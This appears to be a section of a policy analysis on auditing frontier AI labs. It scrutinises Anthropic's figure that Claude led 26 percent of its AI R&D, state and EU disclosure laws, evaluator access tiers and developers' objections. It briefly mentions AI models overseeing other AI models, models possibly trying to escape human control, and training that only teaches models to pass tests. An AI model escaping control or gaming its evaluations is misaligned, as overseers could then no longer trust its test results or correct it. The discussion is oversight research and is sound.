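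### Where the 26 percent comes from

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figure comes from an index that grades work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does everything alone. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means AL4. At this level the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction, with people overseeing it. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

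The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the company's AI both did the work and graded it. Readers can adapt the cement depot worksheet to trace the estimate.

| Step | Who controls it | How it could mislead | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and AI agents do research | Staff and AI agents | A conversation or an hour's thought may leave no record | Observers who note how researchers spend sampled days |
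| Someone divides the work into tasks | Anthropic | Many small tasks can outweigh a few large ones | A recount weighted by hours or importance |
| A model rates the AI's part in each task | Anthropic's models | It may credit AI with work that people did | Outside experts who rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings |
| Someone combines the ratings | Anthropic | The choice of areas and weights can move the total | A published formula and a second calculation |
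| "Claude led 26 percent" | Anthropic | Readers may take "led" to mean "did alone" | The definition of AL4 beside the number |

Weighting tasks by how long they take could greatly change Claude's measured share of the work. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks. Those 26 would each take a person one hour, and the 74 that people lead would each take ten. Claude's share is then 26 percent of the tasks but only 3.4 percent of the hours. If Claude leads the long tasks instead, its share of the hours will be far above 26 percent.

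Rating errors could also account for much of the figure. If Claude really led 15 percent of tasks, and the rating model recognised 90 percent of those but wrongly gave AL4 to 15 percent of the rest, it would report 26 percent. The February result makes such errors less likely, because the same rate of false credits would have produced about 15 percent then, and Anthropic reported less than 1 percent. This comparison holds only if Anthropic rated both months in the same way. By August, AI probably did a large part of the work in many more tasks, and a rater can easily mistake a large part for most of it.

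Outside experts could narrow this down with fairly little effort. If they rated 400 tasks drawn at random from the whole list, the sampling error would be about 4 percentage points either way. They would also need to rate a few tasks whose true level was already known, to measure their own error rate, and check whether the list left out any human work.

METR's interviews are consistent with the general picture. Staff said that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with early signs of more autonomous work. But people who work at the same company and read the same announcements are not a very independent source, and METR's report on the speed of progress did not test the 26 percent figure.

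The meaning of Anthropic's earlier figures depends heavily on what was measured. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code as before coding agents arrived, and that Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a survey of 130 employees, the median estimate of the boost from Mythos Preview was fourfold. Redwood Research's blog post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers one natural reading of that estimate, that the AI was as useful as having every employee think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast, and calls it very unlikely.

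It is also unclear whether Anthropic would want the 26 percent figure to be high or low. A high figure may impress investors, and the company was preparing to sell shares. But it also suggests that the company is close to a threshold in its own safety policy, and gives critics a reason to demand a pause. Anthropic has a clearer incentive to report high safety spending. It estimated that in one week of July, about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research went to safety, and called this estimate conservative. METR had planned to check how the company split its computing power between safety and capabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

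Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of standard methods. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, warns that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify the oversight.

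### What the law requires

Until recently developers published all this voluntarily. Three American states and the European Union now require some of it from the largest ones.

| Law | What the developer discloses | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, and critical incidents within 15 days | State officials; no compulsory outside audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
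| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A safety framework, and critical incidents within 72 hours | State officials; no compulsory outside audit | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Duties similar to those in the other two states | Independent auditors every year from 2028 | Civil penalties |
| The EU's AI Act, for general-purpose models | A public summary of training data; for the most powerful models, risk assessments and serious incidents go to the EU's AI Office | The AI Office, which can demand documents and run its own evaluations | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

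California lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. Developers must describe and explain the redactions as far as secrecy and security allow, and must keep the full version for five years. An investigator can later compare the two texts, as METR did with the August report. California also protects employees who report serious dangers, which gives the state a source of information that managers did not write.

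The fines differ greatly in how well they deter lying. In the inspection game, lying stops being profitable once the chance of being caught reaches the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the fine. Suppose a misleading safety report is worth $10 million to a developer. With a fine of $1 million, the state would have to catch it 91 percent of the time. A developer with a turnover of $50 billion could face an EU fine of $1.5 billion, so a chance of less than 1 percent would be enough. Deterrence in the American states is somewhat stronger than this suggests, because a company can also lose customers in a scandal, and a listed company that misleads investors risks action under securities law.

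Of the three states, Illinois goes furthest towards independent evidence, since officials in the other two work mainly from what the developer sends them. Its audits could still turn out like those in Gujarat before the reform, depending largely on who appoints and pays the auditors and whether anyone repeats a sample of their work. The auditors will also need precise claims to test, because they can easily confirm that a company followed its published framework if the framework only promises to "consider" a risk.

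### Grades of access and assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that the public can tell a brief inspection from a thorough one. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the fourth, they verify continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

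The kind of access matters as well as the amount. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between being able to query a model, inspect its internal workings, and read documents about how the company built and tested it. For its autumn assessment, METR had good access to documents but no direct access to the unreleased models. A future auditor with access to both could rerun a few of the tests to check the company's scores.

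Anthropic has begun to grade access itself. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio's review of one chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object in public |
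| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see; six METR employees have this | Similar to the second |

Reviewers' right to publish has changed quickly. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR, although it redacted nothing. Under the new terms, the company cannot veto findings about risks, incidents or its practices. METR has also asked all developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

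Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, doubts that the field is ready for audits in the strict sense. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies don't yet make structured, standard claims that anyone could verify or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and training may have only taught models to do well on the existing tests. An auditor could therefore certify that a company ran its tests honestly without learning whether the model is safe. Cotra proposes publishing more of the evidence so that other researchers can debate what it means.

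Her objection is strong for claims about whether a model is safe. It is much weaker for details that auditors could check in the company's records, such as the 26 percent, the 6 percent of computing power or the date a filter stopped working, so auditors could start with those.

### Developers' objections

Developers most often object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. The facts that best explain a model's risks, such as how the company trained it, are often the ones a competitor would pay for. But companies in other industries show confidential books to auditors, who owe them secrecy, so this is a better argument against publishing everything than against showing it to an auditor. Secrecy still limits what the public can learn from an audit, because an auditor who can't mention the evidence can publish only a conclusion.

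Access also creates a security risk, because each additional person who has it could leak information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information would help malicious users. The company has reduced the risk by giving METR's staff company hardware and office space, while withholding customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture. Those limits seem reasonable for most questions, but an auditor who needed the architecture to understand a result would be unable to interpret it.

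A shortage of experts is harder to solve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Developers also want to hire the people who could do the job, as the offer to METR's team member shows. Random sampling would let a small team draw reliable conclusions about a large body of records, provided that the team chose the sample and had a complete list to draw from. Requiring auditors to wait a year or two before joining a company they audited would help with the job offers, but it would make recruiting auditors even harder.

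McCandlish's main objection was that a full account of what drives the speed-up would show rivals how to achieve it too, which would make the risks METR worries about worse. This argument deserves more weight than an ordinary appeal to commercial secrecy, because it would hold even if Anthropic cared only about safety. But the company also profits from staying ahead, and an outsider can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction. Publishing the details after six months would make them less useful to rivals but also less useful for oversight, since the models might by then have helped to build their successors.

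Showing the evidence to more people in confidence would avoid that trade-off. A second evaluator, chosen by someone other than Anthropic, could repeat the analysis from the same data and publish only whether it reached the same range. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena METR's full report to Anthropic, which was about 100 pages long before redactions, and credits the idea to the journalist Kelsey Piper. Either step would give the public a second judgment without giving rivals the road map, but the evaluator and Congress would still rely on numbers Anthropic compiled.
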